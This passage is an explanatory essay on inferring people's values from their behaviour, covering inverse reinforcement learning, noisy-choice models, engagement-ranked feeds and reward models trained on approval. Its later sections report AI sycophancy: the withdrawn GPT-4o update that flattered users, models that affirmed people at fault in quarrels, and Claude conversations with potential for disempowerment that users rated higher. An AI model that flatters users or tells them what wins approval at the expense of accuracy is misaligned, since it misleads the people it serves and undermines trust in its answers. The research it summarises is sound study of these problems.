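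A *reward function* gives each action in each situation a number, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour with the highest total. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to a reward function that would make it sensible. The reward function here represents the person's goals, not the reward signals in her brain.

### From behaviour to goals

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described every reward function that would make it so. There are a great many, always including one that gives every action zero reward, since it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This excludes the all-zero function,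 but it is a rule of thumb, and the behaviour doesn't show that the person would lose so much by acting differently.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine can perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own goals, without ever learning what they are. That may be enough for a robot copying a skilled driver. But an assistant that only matched the woman's performance would have her spend eight more evenings on the feed, and to do better it has to know what she was trying to achieve.

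Economists were inferring preferences from choices long before Ng and Russell. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two fields and find that both assume people maximise expected reward, and that in both, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Economists want to know preferences, and not just patterns of behaviour, so that they can predict what people will do in situations with no precedent. For example, Denmark has taxed new cars very heavily for a long time, so there is little record of how Danes react to a lower tax. Researchers inferred what Danes want in a car and used this to simulate the effect of a lower tax.

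The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Drivers are a favourable case because nearly all of them want to reach a destination, whereas nobody knows in advance what the woman wants from her evenings.

### The noisy-choice formula

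People don't make the same choice every time, so a model has to allow for choices that aren't the best available. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common way of doing this, *Boltzmann rationality*. The probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to an exponential of its expected value *U*(*c*):

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × *U*(*c*))

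The number β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. With two options, video worth *V* and a call worth *C*, the formula becomes:

P(video) / P(call) = exp(β × (*V* − *C*))

An observer who knows β can therefore turn the proportions of someone's choices into a difference in value.

Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust explain that a person may always choose what is best for her, but for reasons the observer can't see. For example, the friend is away one evening, and the woman has a headache on another. In that case, choices that look careless may have had good reasons, and the noise measures what the assistant doesn't know.

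The formula can measure how strong a preference is only if the person's choices are sometimes inconsistent. If the woman had watched the feed on all ten evenings, a larger difference in value would always fit her choices better, so no finite estimate would be best. For a similar reason, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly consistent choosers from its results.

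The formula also implies that adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. Suppose the woman installs a second, identical video app. The odds of four to one become four to four to one, and her calls should fall from 20% of evenings to 11%. More likely, the two apps would share the evenings she already spends on video. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this property among the formula's attractions, but they have a more basic objection, that the formula allows only random errors. Random errors tend to cancel out over many evenings, but people also make systematic errors, which push the same way every time.

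### Ten evenings, three readings

The calculation below uses the eight evenings of video and two phone calls from the woman's record. The other figures are invented for illustration.

At face value, with β = 1, the odds of 8 to 2 give exp(*V* − *C*) = 4. So *V* − *C* = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and video is worth about 1.39 more to her than calling.

Now suppose that habit makes her more likely to choose the feed. The phone is already in her hand and the next video starts by itself, which together add 2.0 to the pull of the feed without making it more valuable to her. The odds then give exp(*V* + 2.0 − *C*) = 4, so *V* − *C* = 1.39 − 2.0 = −0.61, which means that calling is worth 0.61 more to her than the feed.

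Or suppose that on 75% of evenings she rules out calling before comparing the two options, because she thinks she doesn't deserve company. She calls on 20% of all evenings, so she chooses calling on 0.20 / 0.25 = 80% of the evenings when she considers it. Those are odds of four to one in favour of calling, so calling is worth 1.39 more.

| Reading | What calling is worth, compared with video | Calls in ten evenings if the habit's pull disappears | Calls in ten evenings if she always considers calling |
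|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 1.39 less | 2 | 2 |
| Habit | 0.61 more | 6.5 | 2 |
| Deservingness | 1.39 more | 2 | 8 |

All three readings give an 80% chance of video on any evening, so they fit the record equally well. The record covers only ten evenings, and even if we take it at face value, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.16 to 2.94. A thousand evenings split in the same proportions would narrow the interval to between 1.23 and 1.54, but would not show which reading is right.

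Whether calls or video come out ahead depends on the invented figures. Video is ahead if either the habit bonus is below 1.39 or calls are ruled out on fewer than 60% of evenings. The experiments on deservingness found mostly small effects, so 75% would be high for most people.

The last two columns suggest that an experiment could help. The assistant might move the video app off the home screen for a while, or get the friend to suggest a call each evening. If the woman then accepted eight out of ten invitations, that would support the deservingness reading. But someone who favored the face-value reading could reply that she accepted because she found it rude to refuse. The experiment distinguishes the readings only if we assume that an invitation makes her consider calling and changes nothing else.

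### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Any habit bonus *b* gives *V* − *C* = 1.39 − *b*, so the choice of *b* can make the feed worth more or less than the call by any amount. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general and that no amount of observation removes it.

In this setup, the observer knows everything that a person's behaviour could show, which is her *policy* π, or what she would do in every possible situation, including any experiment. The observer has to explain the policy with two things that can't be seen, a *reward function* *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. A planner and reward function fit the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

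For any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* that produces π regardless of the rewards, so *p*(*R*) = π. Every reward function is therefore compatible with every policy, and behaviour alone rules out no values. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it has serious consequences for an AI. Whatever the AI does, for some reward function it will fall short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

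The obvious objection is that such a planner is absurd. Scientists also have infinitely many theories that fit their data, and they prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. In machine learning, preferring simple explanations usually removes impossibility results of this kind.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity *K* of a planner and reward pair (*p*, *R*) by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. If a pair fits the policy π, adding a few instructions that apply the planner to the rewards produces the policy. So *K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*, where *c* is small, and no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs can be built from the policy with only a few extra instructions, so their complexity is at most *K*(π) + *c*. These absurd pairs are therefore within 2*c* of the simplest pair that fits.

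Suppose the woman's policy is to open the feed when she is tired and ring her friend when she isn't. Three such pairs explain it:

| Reading | Her rewards | Her planner | What an AI serving those rewards would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward | Leave everything as it is |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Get her to do anything else |
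| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces her policy whatever the rewards are | Anything, since nothing matters to her |

Even a sensible explanation has an opposite that is about as simple. If a planner and a reward function fit the policy, reversing the sign of both also fits and adds only two minus signs. The noisy-choice formula has the same symmetry. If β = −1 and calling is worth 1.39 more than video, the formula again gives an 80% chance of video, but it now describes a woman who tends to choose what she values less.

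Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove the conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". But if it is false, the reasonable explanation is only as simple as the absurd ones, so we still couldn't identify it by choosing the simplest explanation.

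The proof depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct explanation of the woman's behavior takes a single character, but the designer would already have to know the explanation. Taking a program's running time into account doesn't help either.

People nevertheless infer one another's wishes every day, and often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these *normative assumptions* don't come from observation. An AI can have them too, but someone has to choose them.

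### Ignorance and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) makes some of these assumptions explicit. It keeps the noisy-choice formula but adds two systematic errors that agents can make.

People's choices can be a misleading guide to their values when they don't know all the relevant facts. A person acts on what she thinks is probable and updates those beliefs as she sees more. Someone who walks to a noodle shop, finds it closed and eats at the vegetarian café next door may have wanted noodles. A model built on the assumption that she knew the shop was closed would infer that she liked the café.

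The other is a changing attitude to time. In *hyperbolic discounting*, an outcome delayed by *d* counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* sets how steeply the person discounts the future. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, which counts for $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts for $3.23. So the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the smaller one on day 30.

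Evans and colleagues distinguish people who foresee that they would give in to temptation from people who don't. Alice, who is *naive*, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Beth, who is *sophisticated*, knows she would go in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

An observer can work backwards from these paths to what Alice and Beth value. If Alice had only wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to a branch closer to her starting point. Unless she is choosing almost at random or doesn't know about that branch, she probably values the café more, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. Beth's detour is informative because it took extra effort, but she may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

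In another example, the same person eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. Of 50 people given the same evidence, 54% said she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this could easily be an even split, but it suggests that many people don't simply count choices. In a separate test, 120 people who had already seen evidence that she preferred the café gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation.

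The woman's ten evenings fit this model as well. Suppose the feed gives her 4.39 at once and nothing later, while a call gives her nothing at once and 6 the next day. Before discounting, the call is worth 1.61 more than the feed. With *k* = 1, the call is worth 3 to her at nine in the evening, so the feed leads by 1.39 and she opens it four times out of five. Five days ahead, the call would be worth 0.86 and the feed 0.73, so on Monday she may sincerely plan to ring her friend on Saturday.

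Evans and colleagues had to decide which errors were possible, and how likely each was, before seeing any evidence. They note that the 0.59 rises if one assumes very noisy choices are less likely. Their most important assumption is to define a preference as what is worth more before discounting. Under this definition, her plan on Monday reflects her preference, and what she does on Saturday is a lapse. Someone else could say that on Monday she underestimates how much she will want to rest. The model's estimate of how steeply she discounts doesn't show that discounting is a mistake.

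### An impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a platform that wants its users to benefit but sees only how long they stay. They compare it to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

In the model, a user has two selves. Each video appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, and when it does, the user watches the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gains an average of *v* from each video while it is interested, and its interest continues after each video with probability *q*. Each video also takes up time that the user could spend on something else, which would be worth *W*.

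A session has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the user watches 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos, each of which costs her *W*. Altogether:

Expected videos = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self foresees this and she doesn't open the app at all. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

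| Impulsive pull (*p*) | Lasting interest (*q*) | Expected videos | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.5 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 4 |

Sessions of four videos can give the user a benefit of 4 or none, and the platform can't tell which from their length. If the platform makes its videos more compulsive, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". They prove that maximising session length works almost as well as maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value.

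They say openly that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, and most of the result depends on this assumption. The formula gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment. If that enjoyment counted and was worth 1 per extra video, the same as the alternative use of her time, the extra videos would do the user no harm. Under the same model, reading romance novels would be bad for a professor who loves them if her reflective self wanted her to stop.

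In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the woman's reflective self decides whether to open the app, so opening it on eight evenings suggests that she expects to benefit, even if she stays too long. On the habit reading, opening it is part of the problem. They do mention that people can see a platform's content without choosing to visit, for example when a friend shares a video elsewhere. A notification at nine o'clock might also lead her to open the app without her reflective self deciding to.

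### When the model of the person is wrong

A model that includes more kinds of error is more realistic, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask what happens if it leaves out an important bias. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the standard models of behaviour are known to be wrong in most applications, and study how much error each can tolerate. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Skalse and Abate's result that an incorrect model almost always leads to an incorrect reward function.

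An incorrect reward function need not be badly wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* shows that a mistake about how noisy a person is only rescales the inferred rewards. If the woman's β were really 2, the face-value difference would be 0.69 instead of 1.39, and video would still have the higher inferred reward. A person's other mistakes carry over into the inferred rewards. The paper assumes that some reward function close to the real one explains the behaviour, which keeps the resulting error small. A habit bonus of 2.0 violates that assumption because it is large enough to reverse the order of the woman's two options.

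Another approach is to learn the errors from data instead of listing them. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour, however poor the behaviour is. The training examples must include the right answers, so somebody must already know what the people in them wanted. That is easy in a game with a set goal. But anyone who then applies the system to the woman's evenings has to assume that she goes wrong in the same ways as the players did.

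*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) aims to infer the biases themselves from behaviour. This should be easier when the person's goal is clear. If everyone agrees that a driver wants to avoid a parked van, her late swerve is evidence about her attention. But there is no such agreement about what the woman wants from an evening at home.

The models so far also assume that people know their own goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still learning what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. This is close to Wentworth and Lorell's picture of people whose beliefs about their own values can be corrected. In the 2026 paper, an observer sees the person's choices but not how rewarding each one turns out to be.

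What the observer can recover depends on how the person learns. If we assume only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can do well by predicting that the best option is the one she chose last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under this assumption alone, no method can reliably recover how much she values each option. The observer can recover these values, up to a constant, from how often she chooses each option if her choices follow the noisy-choice formula, β is known, and her estimates of her own rewards converge on the truth.

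Both assumptions require her to learn from experience, but she can learn little about phone calls if she rarely makes any. Her choices could become stable even if her estimates never became accurate. An observer who assumed from this stability that she had finished learning would adopt her mistake.

### Evidence that could narrow the options

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers yes-or-no decisions in which a person weighs one kind of mistake against another, and finds that her preferences are easier to identify when she is less certain of the facts. If the woman knows that her friend is free, we learn little from her call about how she weighs a missed conversation against an intrusion. If she thinks there is only a 30% chance that her friend is free and rings anyway, and she decides sensibly, she must mind missing a conversation at least 0.7/0.3, or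 about 2.3, times as much as intruding. The paper extends its results to some people who don't decide optimally.

Statements are the obvious evidence to add. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that researchers have extended the noisy-choice formula to what people say, including direct comparisons between options. But speaking is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers it, and statements need their own model of error. The experiments on choice blindness suggest that such a model should give people's explanations of their choices only limited weight. Statements are still useful because their errors differ from those in other behaviour. Autoplay can keep the woman on the feed, but it doesn't make her say she enjoyed it. If she says she had forgotten that calling was an option, that is slight evidence for the deservingness reading over the face-value reading.

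*Regret* bears more directly on habit and temptation. Evans and colleagues mention a man who smokes every day and wishes he could stop. A model could predict his smoking very well and still miss what he values. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with how long they stay. In the third row of the table above, the user wants two videos and watches four. They also suggest offering breaks. A break makes little difference to a user who is still interested, but one who was staying only on impulse is likely to leave. They admit that this depends on the designer's intuition about what a break does, which data alone can't supply. Inferring values from regret also requires an assumption about why people feel it. The woman may regret an evening on the feed because she missed her friend, or because she has read that screens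 are bad for her.

*Physiology* might help by showing how a choice came about. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob's confident play suggests that his could be even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could tell whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob, but only if they knew what each part of the procedure represented.

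This is hard to do in the brain because "wanting" and "liking" are partly separate processes, and a measurement of one can't stand in for the other. If researchers could measure both in the woman, strong "wanting" with little "liking" for the feed would support the habit interpretation. They would still have to assume that "liking" is the better guide to what she values, which is not always true, since someone can value sitting with a dying parent without liking it.

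People probably rely most on shared human psychology when they infer one another's values. Heylighen notes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that people know without being told that others dislike pain, cold, hunger and exclusion. He traces such values to natural selection, which has given animals internal guides to what helps them survive, such as the bitter taste that makes them spit out a berry.

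Natural selection works on what animals do, so evolution does not refute the anti-rational reading. An animal that valued starvation and always acted against its values would eat as well as any other. To dismiss the anti-rational reading, one has to assume that people generally act in line with their values. This assumption is very reasonable, and an AI could safely start from it. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that human goals are not the same as evolution's, so evolutionary origins do not settle what people value today.

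Heylighen also defines values as systematic preferences, which people show by consistently choosing one option over another. By that definition, the feed would come close to being one of the woman's values, because she chooses it on eight evenings out of ten. What people have in common is more useful as a starting estimate. Most people value having friends, so an assistant could reasonably start by assuming that she probably cares at least somewhat about hers. It would learn less from this about how she prefers to spend a Tuesday evening, because many people with good friends would rather be left alone.

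## What happens when AI systems learn from statements, clicks and approval

Companies that build assistants and feeds rely on signals that people already produce in large numbers, such as the instructions they write, the posts they linger on and the answers they mark with a thumbs-up, without waiting for a good model of human error. Researchers have compared each of these signals with something else that people said or did. They could not observe anyone's values, so a mismatch shows only that two signals disagree, not which of them, if either, is closer to what the person values.

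### Written instructions and past choices

If the woman wants her assistant to act for her, she can write down what she wants or let it study what she has done. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares these two ways of informing an AI agent. Between February and April 2026, participants went through 13 pairs of lotteries online and chose one lottery from each. They then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf, and could look back at their earlier choices as they wrote. Afterwards they chose from 13 new but similar pairs. One randomly drawn choice, made by either the participant or an agent, decided a cash bonus, so participants had a financial reason to write good instructions.

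Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy the participant's written instructions, then counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted. They excluded people who had pasted text into their instructions or written nothing informative, which left 267 participants.

| What the agent knew | New choices it predicted | Out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
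| Nothing about the person | 65% | 8.5 |
| Two of the person's choices, on easy questions | 68% | 8.8 |
| The person's written instructions | 71% | 9.2 |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% | 9.5 |
| All 13 choices | 74% | 9.6 |

An agent that knew nothing about the person got 65% of the questions right. Choices raised this to 74% and instructions to 71%, a difference of less than half a question in 13. Two choices on harder questions were enough to match the instructions.

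The instructions that Claude wrote did about as well as the choices themselves, so the information can be put into words. Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble writing down their preferences. But some participants, like the shoppers who denied that position had influenced them, may not have known which rule they were following. If so, practice at writing wouldn't help them much. Results also depend on who writes the instructions. When GPT-5.4 both wrote them and acted on them, it predicted only 71% of choices.

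Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two worked equally well for the rest. Participants weren't good at deciding which signal the agent should use for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. Most of them picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

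All these figures measure how well an agent copies someone's choices, not how well it serves their values. Suppose a man is offered $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40, and he takes the $30. He is then offered a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40, and he chooses the chance of $40. The odds come from the experiment, but the prizes are invented. The chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so someone who maximised expected utility would favour the same prize both times. Many people don't, and economists call such patterns Allais-type behaviour.

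Now suppose the man's instructions are to go for the higher average payout, but he takes the safe money again when similar questions come up. The agent given his instructions will gamble, and the experiment will count that as a mistake. The agent given his choices will probably take the safe money and score a point. If asked about this, he might say he stands by the instruction and was tempted by the safe money. Or he might say he hates going home with nothing and forgot to mention it. The agent that copied his choices served him better only if he gives the second answer, but it gets the same score either way.

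The advantage of choices came mainly from people like him. The two agents did about equally well among participants who showed none of these patterns. Each additional pattern lowered the score by 2.6 points for the agent with choices and by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions.

Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their statements and choices diverge, which can happen because people give too much weight to the present. The woman's evenings are an example.

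Some agents will have both kinds of information and must decide which to follow. When the choices and the instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Ellis and Huang think the difference reflects how the two companies train their models. Whether an assistant gives more weight to what the woman says or to what she does may therefore depend on which company built it.

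### What people ask of AI

Written statements can express conditions that are hard to infer from a record of choices. For example, one survey respondent wrote that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 answers from this survey, which asked English-speaking online workers in 75 countries how an AI should behave. The answers averaged about 40 words.

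Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by a helpful and friendly manner, at 23%. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the AI to present every side so that they could make up their own minds. Others wanted it to cite reliable sources, preferably ones that reflect expert consensus. A few wanted unpopular views that they thought others would censor, which can contradict the experts. An AI that reports the medical consensus on vaccines could therefore seem truthful to one group and dishonest to another. In one conversation from the same dataset, a user dismissed factually correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

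Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also examined 50 such conversations between participants and AI models. Twelve of the models' responses contained factual claims, and nine of these had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. If those users wanted the truth, they chose against it, probably because they couldn't spot the mistakes rather than because they secretly cared less about accuracy. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

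The percentages are rough, because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49). They also reflect what came to mind first. None of the 1,500 respondents asked for self-respect, a sense of belonging or meaning in life, though surely some of them value these things. The question was about how an AI should behave, and people may not look to an AI for them.

### Clicks on Twitter

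Platforms rarely know what users would say they want to see, so feeds mostly learn from *engagement*, which includes clicks, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked whether people wanted what this kind of ranking gave them. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read all of these tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

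Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Those political tweets also expressed much more anger (by 0.75), and the algorithm's selection as a whole contained more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm.

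The audit therefore suggests a gap, at least for politics, between what people engage with and how they judge it when asked. We would expect roughly this if an impulsive self did the scrolling and a reflective self filled in the survey. But the differences in ratings are small, and Milli and colleagues compared the survey answers with Twitter's engagement-based ranking, not with each participant's own clicks.

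Survey answers may not be closer to people's values than clicks are. Milli and colleagues tested a feed based on such answers by re-ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets and keeping the top ten. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed. Fewer were hostile political tweets, but mostly because the feed dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed had fewer tweets from that side overall.

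A person might endorse such a feed and still value being fair to opponents, or hearing when her own party has done something wrong. Milli and colleagues could reduce the hostility without shutting out the other side by ranking less hostile tweets above more hostile ones that the reader had rated equally. However, this rule came from the researchers, not from anything readers had said they wanted. The re-ranking also used only about twenty tweets, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce.

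The data are more than three years old and come from before Twitter became X, so the figures may not hold for the current feed. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger experiment, run in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the experiment. They didn't ask whether people wanted to see particular posts, as the earlier audit did, but their experiment shows some of the algorithm's effects on people over a longer period.

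Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current political news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on their wellbeing, measured by life satisfaction. Life satisfaction is a blunt measure, though, and a change of feed could matter to someone without affecting it.

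Milli and colleagues found that people felt worse about the other political side immediately after reading the algorithm's tweets, but Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in *affective polarization*, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. The immediate reactions may fade or be too weak to show up in answers to general questions about parties.

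Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people's views, probably because the algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Milli and colleagues used the list of accounts each person followed as their baseline because it looks like a record of deliberate decisions, though they noted that the algorithm influences whom people follow. A system that later inferred someone's preferences from such a list would partly be learning from the previous system's recommendations.

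### From ratings to a reward model

Language models usually learn from people's approval through a *reward model*. People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. The reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's picks, usually by the noisy-choice formula, with the score in place of value and β = 1. If 80% of people pick answer A, the model learns to score it 1.39 higher than B, by the same calculation as in the example of the feed and the phone call. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

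As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, a comparison of two answers doesn't record why someone preferred one or how strongly, and training usually merges everyone's comparisons into a single score. In their survey, 131 people wanted AI to seem human and 76 wanted it not to. If these 207 people chose accordingly between a chatty answer and a plain one, the chatty answer would score 0.54 higher, and a language model trained hard on that score would be chatty with all of them, including the 76.

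The formula also counts every kind of approval as quality. If people prefer an answer because it agrees with them, the reward model learns to give agreement higher scores. Training on approval can therefore encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

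OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

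Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model.

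OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The incident is good evidence that approval data can look favorable while a model gets worse by its developer's own standards. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, changed several things in the same update and gave no figures that would separate their effects.

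In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking people later whether they are satisfied should help with advice they come to regret, but it would help less when they never find out the advice was bad.

### Agreeable advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often models take the user's side and how this affects people. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, eleven AI models disagreed with that judgment in 51% of cases.

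The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel of this kind, imagined being the person at fault and read an AI's response. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI for eight rounds. Each participant got either a sycophantic AI, which affirmed what they had done, or one that didn't. The table shows how the sycophantic group's answers differed from the other group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

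| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 2.04 higher | 1.04 higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | 1.45 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Rated quality of the AI's responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that compared the two AIs on ratings alone would choose the sycophantic one, even though it left people less willing to reconcile.

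If the woman had forgotten her friend's birthday and asked her assistant whether she should apologise, she might well give a thumbs-up to a reply saying that she has had a hard month and her friend will understand. She would probably rate advice to ring and say sorry lower, even if the friendship matters more to her than feeling better for an hour.

But being less willing to apologise isn't always bad. In the imagined quarrels, the forum had already decided who was wrong, but in the real ones the AI heard only one side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants also answered just after the chat, so their answers show what they intended to do, not what they did. Still, the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so participants approved of advice that left out something most people would want to consider before deciding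 whether to apologise.

### How users rated Claude

Experiments like these show what sycophantic AI can do, but not how often such effects occur in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, are from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers had Claude classify the conversations to protect users' privacy.

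They were looking for *disempowerment*, which they defined as the extent to which an AI leads someone to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript doesn't usually show what the user values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. For example, they counted conversations in which Claude confirmed a far-fetched suspicion, passed judgement on a user's partner, or wrote personal messages that the user seemed to send unchanged.

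Even the most common severe cases, in which Claude had serious potential to distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in only about one in 1,300 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Users often asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, and it sometimes answered with claims about what they deserved. Someone who already thinks she deserves little could take such an answer seriously.

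Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations overall. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

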